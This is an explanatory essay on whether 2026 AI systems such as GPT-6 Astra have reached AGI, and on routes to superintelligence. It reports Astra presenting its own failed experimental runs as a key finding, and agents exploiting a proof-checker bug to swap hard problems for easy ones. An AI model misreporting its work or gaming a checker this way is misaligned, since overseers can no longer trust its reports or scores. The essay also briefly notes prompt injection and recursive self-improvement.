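Astra's most striking result is on ARC-AGI-3, a test that allows comparison with people. It is the latest test from ARC Prize, the organisation behind François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to experiment to work out the goal and how the game behaves, then plan a way to win. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public before launch, and people can solve all of them.

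ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra two scores, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Under the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness, called the provider adapter, also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long histories so that Astra could reuse earlier work.

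ARC Prize ran both versions at six settings of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
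| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | about $37,000 | about $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |

The two headline scores come from different settings, but the gap remains when the settings match. At high effort, the adapter raised the score from 54.8 to 99.9 per cent and cut the cost by more than half. With the adapter, the level of effort made little difference. This suggests that Astra could usually work out the rules of a game, and that its main trouble under the standard harness was retaining what it had worked out.

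With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. Whether Astra learns "as efficiently as a human" still depends on what one counts, because people are far cheaper in both pay and energy. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, and estimates that the electricity to run a brain for that long would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

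Astra also invented a compact shorthand for recording where objects were and which moves to make next. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but said the key question was how robust the ability is. Huxiu adds that Astra discards the shorthand after each task, so nothing builds up from one task to the next. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, and an adapter that preserves reasoning during a game does not provide that kind of memory.

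ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told ACS, an Australian computing society, that the test measures only one part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is general.

### The model or the whole system?

OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* gives the 99.9 per cent score. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Both scores are accurate, so which one matters depends on what we are trying to classify. Wu says the lower score comes closer to measuring the model, while the higher one measures a complete, specially optimised system.

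Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system for several reasons. Companies often keep the inner workings of their products secret, the parts may be hard to separate, and a bare model's score would be a poor guide to the performance of the product customers use. Human brains also have specialised parts, but exams measure a person's overall performance without subtracting the contribution of, say, the hippocampus. The standard harness is still better for comparing models from different companies, since every model gets the same help.

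The stage model seems better applied to the whole system, because the whole system is what will do people's jobs or slip out of their control. But this makes the boundaries between stages less clear, because an engineer can raise a system's score by 36 points or more without retraining the underlying AI model. A system could in principle enter a new stage because someone improved its memory software. Anyone who says that "Astra" has reached AGI should therefore specify whether they mean the model alone or the model with particular software.

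The AGI Society warns that a company whose various models can together do everything does not necessarily have one general system. For example, within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it.

### Ten tasks for a general machine

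Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, jokes and twists included, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and its characters' motives.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making up facts.
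4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
7. Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize with little or no human involvement.
8. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, again with little or no human involvement.
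9. Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage treat success at eight or more of the tasks as strong evidence of generality. The tasks are so varied that a system could hardly pass by being good at one kind of thing. Forrester objects that several of them look more like superintelligence than AGI, and the scoring supports this objection. A system that did all the ordinary tasks perfectly would score only seven, so to reach eight it would also have to write a prize-worthy book or screenplay or make a Nobel-level discovery. Very few people could do that. The threshold is therefore a good sufficient condition for AGI but a poor necessary one, since a system that scores six might also be general.

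Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result is relevant to the video-game task, and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task. Neither is enough to pass, because the tasks require handling almost any game and arbitrary proofs. 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release* reports that Marcus thought Astra met only one or two of the ten, but 0dev is an anonymous aggregator and a weak source.

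### A test on real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do its own employees' jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first large round of tests, in October. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got roughly the background a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

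Epoch graded the results against the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65 per cent of the items on the grading sheets. A manager would still have rejected or sent back every output behind those scores, so they do not mean that Epoch could hand over 65 per cent of its work.

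One failure shows why the missing 35 per cent matters. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who trusted the report would have been misled, and a supervisor would have had to understand the whole experiment to catch the mistake.

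By November there were newer models. Hong (2026) again tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

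This is some of the best evidence against the September claims, but it has limits. Epoch is one small organisation with high standards, and most well-educated adults would probably fail its tasks too. Epoch also drops tasks that AI has mastered, so the remaining ones will tend to be those AI can't do. It removed a basic chart-making task before the October results because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

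The Remote Labor Index is a broader check. It measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, in fields from architecture to audio, at least as well as a paid professional did. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8 per cent of projects, up from 2.5 per cent for the best agent when the index began. That is fast progress, but it is still far from most economically valuable work, which is OpenAI's own standard for AGI. Newer models have come out since the report.

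### Is AGI already here?

The best case that today's systems have reached general intelligence treats breadth, not skill, as the mark of AGI, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig did in 2023. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas explains where that breadth comes from. Companies trained the first large language models only to predict the next word, but doing that well requires knowledge of almost everything people write about. He therefore thinks language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader ability. He accepts that people are different, since someone with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics or play chess. A language model has no such clean division between language and reasoning.

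Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks have also argued, in Nature, that AGI is already here. Their case is stronger because nobody expects people to be competent at everything. A judge who can't read a circuit diagram still has general intelligence, and so does an electrician who can't write a sonnet. If we held people to the standard that critics apply to Astra, we might have to conclude that there are no general intelligences.

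The case that today's systems fall short of general intelligence is strongest on learning and reliability. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, and that it would read far less than people do and learn much better from it. That is a higher bar than human-level intelligence, but the complaint about learning is fair, because a system that starts afresh with each task does not get better every week as a new accountant does.

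Even when a system has the right skills, it may not be reliable. According to Huxiu, GPT-6 can work independently for 12 hours if we accept a 50 per cent chance of success, but for only 70 minutes if we want 80 per cent. Few employers would keep someone who failed half of their day-long assignments. Marcus also expected Astra to have a lot of trouble with open-ended, real-world tasks.

Ben Goertzel's objection is more puzzling. He told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. But a machine that could do whatever Goertzel can do would be an AGI by almost anyone's standards. The missing spark counts against calling Astra an AGI only if ordinary people have it, and Goertzel may have meant a quality that is rare among people too.

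On balance, Astra and its rivals are general in Agüera y Arcas's sense, but they do not meet definitions that require a system to match a competent adult in every area. People who accept all the test results above could still give either answer, depending on which definition they use.

Two founders of Google DeepMind spoke of AGI as still to come, even after Astra's release. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested a test in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, as Einstein did a few years later. In November, according to Digg, Shane Legg provisionally estimated a 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning an agent that can do the cognitive things we would typically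 expect a person to do. The two forecasts are compatible because Legg's standard is lower. Almost nobody could pass the Einstein test, so a machine might meet Legg's standard years before it could pass.

### Is there a boundary to cross?

Today's systems are hard to classify largely because their abilities are uneven. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. By that standard, he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". From a single prompt, it turned a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console and wrote six games for it. It also planned a business that would tell equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects, using public agendas from 201 local governments. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan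 from a team of MBA students.

Then Mollick asked for an enjoyable website based on a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but found none of them itself. This resembles Epoch's finding that models prefer their own output to better human work. In 2026, models seem to be weaker at judging the quality of work than at knowledge.

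On one view, the boundary of AGI is vague but real. Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute compares reaching AGI with driving into the Bay Area. No line on the road marks the arrival, and passengers can argue about whether the outer suburbs count, but a driver in the middle of San Francisco has certainly arrived. Wu reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that we may not find a turning point even afterwards.

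On this view, we should expect disputes like the one over Astra when a system is near the threshold for AGI. People who use different definitions can keep disagreeing about a system for years after it has met some of them. Huxiu is therefore wrong to argue that the disagreement itself proves AGI has not arrived, on the grounds that a real arrival would end the dispute.

A deeper objection is that AI systems are moving in many directions at once, unlike Irving's driver, who gets steadily closer to the Bay Area. Which system is ahead depends on which ability we measure. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, scored Astra at a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, while Fable 5.1 beat it by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested newer models on 206 professional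 tasks in 11 fields and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, but found it bad at software engineering. We have to decide how much each ability matters before we can say which of two such systems is more intelligent.

This objection defeats the idea that intelligence is one quantity, like temperature, with AGI at a certain number of degrees, but it still allows for a vague boundary. If a system did at least as well as a typical adult at every mental ability, it would count as matching one however we weighted the abilities, and if it did worse at all of them, it would not. The weights matter only in mixed cases, and every leading system is one, with some abilities at or above the level of a typical adult and others still far below it.

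The middle stage of the stage model, a system about as intelligent as a person, might never exist. If AGI requires a system to match people at everything, it arrives only when the system's weakest ability reaches human level, and by then its other abilities may be far beyond that. The first system to meet this strict definition would probably be vastly better than people at mathematics and barely as good as they are at judging whether its own report is worth reading.

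## What would count as superintelligence, and how could AI reach it?

A superintelligence would have to far surpass people in almost every field. A system that did so in mathematics but only just matched people at everything else might count as an AGI, but it would not be a superintelligence. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* keeps this requirement and distinguishes three forms a superintelligence could take.

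A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A mind running a thousand times faster could do a year's thinking in about nine hours, but a kettle that boils in three minutes would seem to take about two days. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, such a mind might partly cope with the slowness of physical events by being very small or living in a virtual world.

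A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is best at jobs that split easily into parts, and adding members or organising them better can improve it. Bostrom's 1998 definition excluded companies and the scientific community, so a collective would have to be far ahead of any such institution across many fields to qualify.

A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. The usual comparison is between people and other animals. For example, a thousand chimpanzees could not draft a lease, even in a thousand years.

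Each form suits different tasks. Someone who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel might be only slightly quicker than one. Bostrom argues that this matters less in the long run, because each form could eventually create the others. But speed alone doesn't guarantee that a mind is clever enough to invent a better one. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, also separates speed from intelligence. If a whole society of digital minds sped up together, its members might notice only ordinary progress.

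### DeepMind's bar

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a more specific standard. Under it, an ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge of 2010, and it must finish in about a tenth of the time or less. It must be able to do this on virtually every kind of task that people care about.

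Thirty thousand experts working for ten years would put in 300,000 years of work, roughly the effort of a whole specialised research field. An ASI would have to do better in about a year. The definition limits the experts to the technology of a fixed date because people become more capable as their tools improve, so the standard would otherwise keep rising. With unlimited technology, the experts could even build an ASI and have it do the work.

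This bar is higher than Bostrom's. A system much smarter than the best chemist, diplomat and novelist would meet his 1998 definition, but a large company might still design a better airliner. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. They also allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, which avoids having to decide whether it is an individual or a group.

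They considered an alternative, the "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as with a large group of people helping. A system that finds 100 useful drugs alone but 130 with a team of chemists would not qualify, even if the chemists could find only five without it.

Genewein and colleagues rejected this definition partly because it could set a much higher bar for superintelligence, since people might go on adding something to very powerful systems. They also thought it could mislead readers into thinking that people would be obsolete. Even if people could no longer improve an ASI's thinking, they would still be needed to direct it towards results they find useful.

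### A scale with a top end

Genewein and colleagues do not draw an exact line between AGI and ASI. They rely instead on the idea that intelligence is a continuum, which they take from a formal measure that Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed. (Both also worked on *From AGI to ASI*.) Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn it into a formula:

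Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, which could be a program or a person.
- **μ** is an environment, which includes both a situation and a rule for giving rewards. Chess is one example, with a reward for winning.
- **E** is the set of all environments whose workings a computer could in principle calculate, provided that the total reward can never exceed 1.
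- **V(μ, π)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of its results everywhere.

A toy version shows how the formula gives breadth a higher score. It has three environments, of 2, 3 and 10 bits, with weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. A generalist that earns half the reward in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the third scores about 0.19. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score below a very basic program that keeps a table of which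 actions have led to reward.

The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but we would not think someone clever for choosing it. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents that make the simpler guess.

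*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The objection has force, because looking after a sick child is a very complex environment and so counts for almost nothing in the formula, while a trivial game of alternating between two buttons counts for a lot. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours. The measure does determine which of two systems with uneven abilities is more intelligent, but only with weights that many people would not choose.

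The formula gives the stage model an upper limit, because a theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world and assigns higher probabilities to simpler ones. After each observation, it updates those probabilities, works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No agent can have a higher weighted average score, though a specialised program could still beat AIXI at a particular task.

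Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment, and even if one could, the planning would take an infeasible amount of computation. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the measure cannot directly test real agents for similar reasons. We therefore cannot use it to judge how close a system is to ASI. Researchers can, however, write programs that approximate AIXI and improve with more computation. The theory gives us reason to think that the scale extends beyond human level, but it does not establish how far up the scale a physical machine could get.

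### What computing power can and cannot give a digital mind

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow as computers improve:

| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | A model can read several books in seconds. |
| Internal speed | More chips let it think faster or follow many lines of thought at once. |
| Memory | It can keep far more in mind than a person and memorise large parts of the internet. |
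| Freedom from one body | It can move to a better computer, perhaps while still running. |
| Exact copying | Its owners can copy a trained expert, memories included, and pause or restore the copies. |
| Shared experience | Copies can replay what another copy has seen, or directly share what it has learned. |

Bostrom's chapter compares the hardware of computers and brains. According to *Superintelligence 5*, electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and can communicate about two million times faster. People benefit from better computers too, but they cannot add a second brain or copy a colleague's memories.

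These advantages lead most directly to the speed and collective forms of superintelligence. A million copies of a mediocre lawyer would produce a lot of legal advice very quickly, but the advice would still be mediocre. To reach the quality form, a system must use its extra speed and memory to think better, which is harder to predict.

Even a superintelligence would have limits. Information cannot travel faster than light, and computation uses energy. A trial of whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years still takes ten years, unless someone can simulate the human body well enough to replace the trial. Building a factory takes time and materials. A superintelligence would also lack information that nobody has measured, so it could not predict everything.

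Mathematics also sets limits. Some statements can't be proved within a given system of rules, and no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever finish. Some solvable problems would take an impractical amount of computation. Playing chess perfectly seems to be one of them, since it requires searching a vast number of possible games. But today's programs beat every person without playing perfectly, so a limit on perfect solutions may matter little in practice. Genewein and colleagues admit that we can't determine from the known limits whether an ASI could cure ageing.

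### The Navier–Stokes test case

For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the Navier–Stokes equations allow a smooth flow to develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's AI agents answered the Navier–Stokes question. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. It set groups of agents to work on all the open problems, using an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Some groups tried to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents first found a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

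OpenAI's staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler result, and used the company's coding tool Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. About 88 hours after the first agents had started, a group of roughly 10,000 found a proof that a fluid at rest can develop a singularity when a smooth outside force acts on it. Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step.

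Work on Navier–Stokes alone took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an OpenAI estimate that the computation cost several million dollars.

The approach came from two people, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, who had worked out how to build a singularity from an infinite series of well-behaved layers, according to Quanta Magazine. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a messy outside force, and the remaining step was to make that force smooth. Scientific American adds that most experts had left the force out of the equations because they assumed it made no difference.

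DeepMind's bar has several parts, and the result meets them to different degrees:

| What the bar requires | What happened |
|---|---|
| Outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts | The agents answered a question that had defeated mathematicians for decades, but nobody had ever put that many experts on it. |
| Allow the experts ten years and the technology of 2010 | The agents used a human method from the 2020s, which a team starting in 2010 would have had to invent. |
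| Finish in a tenth of the time or less | The agents took 88 hours, about a thousandth of ten years. |
| Succeed reliably | The agents solved Navier–Stokes and a related problem. OpenAI reported no solutions to the other Millennium problems it had tried. |
| Do this on virtually all tasks | The agents worked only on mathematics. |

The speed is extraordinary, and the system may well have met the standard on this one problem. We can't be sure, because we don't know what 30,000 mathematicians would have achieved by 2020. The evidence on reliability is also incomplete, because OpenAI moved agents off the other problems before they had much time to work on them.

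The agents fall short of superintelligence most clearly in breadth, since they excelled in only one field, as AlphaGo and AlphaFold did. Mathematics also suits AI agents unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof, whereas nobody can check a peace treaty or a school reform plan in 17 hours.

People also played a large part in the success. They chose the problems, divided the agents, noticed which result was promising and redirected the effort. The agents might have done as well without this help, but we cannot tell from the experiment. A dispute over credit makes the human contribution harder to measure. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using AI to develop the same approach. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products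 helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the episode raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

### More computing power and data

Besides recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, Genewein and colleagues describe three routes from AGI to ASI. The most familiar is to keep adding computing power and data. Developers can use the extra computing power to train a larger model, let a model think longer about each problem, or run more copies.

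Performance has often improved predictably as developers increased model size, training data and computation. The balance between model size and data also matters. DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed larger models that had been trained on too little data for their size.

To estimate how quickly this route might proceed, Genewein and colleagues combine three trends, most of which they measure over the past decade:

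- Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year.
- Investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times a year.
- Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance to about a third each year, which has the same effect as tripling the hardware.

Multiplying 1.5 by 2.5 by 3 gives 11.25, or roughly 10. Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, therefore grows about tenfold a year. After ten years it would be ten billion times greater. A company that can run one copy of an AI system today could then run ten billion copies, which is more than the number of people alive.

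This calculation assumes that all three trends continue and that their effects multiply. The investment trend is the most doubtful, because spending that grows 2.5-fold a year grows about 9,500-fold in a decade. A company that spent $10 billion on hardware this year would have to spend about $95 trillion in ten years, which is most of what the world economy now produces in a year.

If investment stopped growing, the other two trends would still combine to a factor of 4.5. Genewein and colleagues cautiously assume that the cost of running a fixed AI job falls at least fourfold a year. If the Navier–Stokes effort cost $4 million, the same work would cost about $4 after ten years at that rate. Today's AI could therefore become extremely cheap to run even if its abilities never improved.

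Tenfold annual growth in effective compute could improve AI's abilities at very different rates. If each equal improvement needs ten times as much effective compute, ability rises by one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think the true rate could lie anywhere between these.

They also doubt that brute force is enough. A strong chess program examines only a tiny share of possible games, and it must select those games well. Giving today's models more time to think soon stops improving their results. More computing power would probably have to come with better ways of using it.

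### New methods

Developers currently train a model to predict text and other data, refine it with further training, and then leave it mostly unchanged. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that this method is not enough to reach even AGI. Researchers are trying to let models keep learning after release, remember much more, and plan by simulating the effects of their actions.

More radical changes might replace today's model designs or use chips that work more like neurons. Usually, researchers run into a limit, and then someone finds a method that avoids it in small experiments. A company then has to pay for a large test, because the benefit may not show in a small model. The test can be expensive, since existing chips and software may suit the old method better. If the test succeeds, the new method might need much less data or energy, and adding computing power becomes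 worthwhile again.

Nobody can forecast such a discovery by extending a line on a graph. A breakthrough might come next month or take thirty years.

The theoretical agent AIXI offers some support for the view that the current approach could bring AI much closer to superintelligence. AIXI combines a predictor that considers every computable pattern with a planner that chooses actions. Training a large model to predict text produces a very rough version of the predictor, and the software that turns a model into an agent adds some planning. Genewein and colleagues conclude that no known theoretical barrier stops current methods, with improvements, from reaching superintelligence, but they describe the argument as neither complete nor conclusive. It also doesn't establish how much computation would be needed.

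### Collectives of agents

Even if individual AI systems stopped improving at human level, companies could still run more of them, and the agents might achieve together what none could alone. An agent with a hard problem would split it into parts, start copies of itself, and give each copy a part and the relevant training. A copy that got stuck could split its part again. The agents would then check and combine their results.

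Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to organise such a group. In a centralised company, an AGI chief executive could talk to every worker, so the company would need fewer layers of managers to pass on summaries. In a market, agents would buy and sell work, and prices would direct them to the jobs that others valued most.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence has always grown through social interaction. Primates became more intelligent as their groups got larger. Language then let people build on the knowledge of earlier generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let them coordinate over longer periods. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy the accounts helped to run, so the system was in effect more intelligent than the scribe. Large language models continue the sequence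 because they learn from the written record of this social activity.

Their other evidence comes from inside AI models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 often work through hard problems by producing something like a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. Evans and colleagues report that encouraging these debates made the models more accurate. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made the debates more common.

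They conclude that the idea of one giant mind making itself godlike is "almost certainly wrong". They expect a society of billions of people and even more AI agents, in which the most important design work will be on institutions, such as digital versions of courts and markets.

The history is a good reason to take collectives seriously, but it does not justify so much confidence. Human brains have changed little since the first scribes, so better organisation was almost the only way for human intelligence to grow. With AI, engineers can improve both the individual minds and their organisation. The debates inside reasoning models support the case for collectives, but they also show that a single system can contain the kind of argument that Evans and colleagues value in a group.

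*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a single fast mind could do anything a comparable collective could, without spending time on communication. It could try one approach in the morning and another in the afternoon. On this view, collectives are useful mainly when nobody can make a single mind fast enough.

Agents working in groups do not yet specialise much. Genewein and colleagues say that the groups gain mostly from working in parallel, since their members are often the same general model with different instructions. Thousands of agents worked together productively in the Navier–Stokes effort, but OpenAI did not report a comparison with the same computing power spread over fewer agents, so it is unclear how much the group's size helped.

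### The technical obstacles

All three routes could run into trouble. Leaving aside a deliberate slowdown, Genewein and colleagues list six obstacles and possible ways round each.

**Data.** Developers may run out of good new text this decade. They could train models on AI-written text, but doing so repeatedly without filtering it can make models worse. A better way may be to follow AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. It used extra computation to find better moves than its first guesses, then trained on those moves. This works well where there is a way to tell good answers from bad ones, such as the rules of a game. Simulations and agents' own experience could supply more data, though a marriage or a war would be much harder to simulate well than chess.

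Cost and energy may limit progress, because larger systems need more money, chips, power stations and land. Moving data between chips can also take so long that much of the extra computing power is wasted. Revenue from useful AI is helping to pay for larger systems, and better algorithms are reducing their cost, but progress would depend far more on efficiency once investment could no longer grow 2.5 times a year.

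**The limits of neural networks.** Today's models invent facts, and hidden instructions in a document can trick them. They also learn mostly from records of what other people did, which can be a poor way to learn the effects of one's own actions. Genewein and colleagues reply that each of these problems has shrunk to some degree in newer models, as developers added memory, tools and practice in simulated tasks. That makes a smooth path to superintelligence plausible, though these problems could keep shrinking for years without disappearing.

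Research gets harder over time. Sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues answer that artificial researchers are much easier to multiply than human ones. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, partly through higher spending, a company could run 18 times as many after a little over a year. On a fixed budget, effective compute would grow 4.5 times a year and the same increase would take about two years, which is still much faster than training people.

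However, more researchers may not mean proportionally more discoveries. One reader of *Superintelligence 5* counted major advances and estimated that the number per scientist fell between a thousandfold and ten-thousandfold from 1800 to 2000. The reader blamed poor organisation, because scientists cannot keep up with everything their colleagues find. Another reader, who had worked on graphene, replied that the easy experiments were gone and each new one was harder than the last. This informal count is weak evidence, but the cause matters because AI agents that share everything they learn could largely fix the organisational problem, while harder experiments would slow them down too.

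**Dependence on human concepts.** Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind researchers, argues that models trained on human writing may only recombine ideas that people already have. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no science from Newton onward, could work out general relativity. The Navier–Stokes proof is fairly consistent with this concern, since the agents extended a method that people had invented.

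But no single person could have gone from pre-Newtonian science to relativity either, since it took many people more than two centuries. A model that failed this test would fall short of DeepMind's ASI but could still be as inventive as a human scientist. Genewein and colleagues suggest that agents could form new concepts by experimenting on the world, though this would take time. A large collective of agents, if fast enough, might also surpass human institutions while using only human concepts.

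Developers improve a system by measuring whether a change has helped. This becomes difficult when the system's answers are better than any people can produce, or when people can't judge them quickly enough. AI systems could set tests for each other or compete in games, which have no upper limit on skill. Developers could also give a system an open-ended goal, such as making scientific discoveries, but they might wait years to find out whether it had improved.

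Strong systems may also exploit faults in a test. Genewein and colleagues describe a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with an easy one, and others copied the trick, which shows how a group's score can rise without its mathematics improving. Some agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and finally organised a boycott. They had no power to stop the cheats, but the study offers some hope that AI can help to police AI.

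DeepMind's own bar has the same problem. Nobody will assemble tens of thousands of experts, give them ten years and computers from 2010, and repeat this for a wide range of tasks, as applying it properly would require. Genewein and colleagues accept that people may not easily recognise an ASI, especially if they only give it ordinary work. For example, an office that used an ASI to write emails might notice only that it wrote them well.

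## Could AI that does AI research make the last step sudden?

Genewein and colleagues describe a fourth route from AGI to superintelligence, recursive self-improvement, in which each improved AI does the next round of improvement. The other routes depend on how quickly companies can buy chips and find new methods. In this one, the AIs doing the research become faster and more numerous as the research succeeds, which is the main reason to think the last step could be short.

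### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, gave the idea its classic form in 1965. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes the passage and points out that Good implicitly assumed the process could repeat. With that assumption added, the argument runs:

1. An "ultraintelligent" machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
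2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. There would therefore be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

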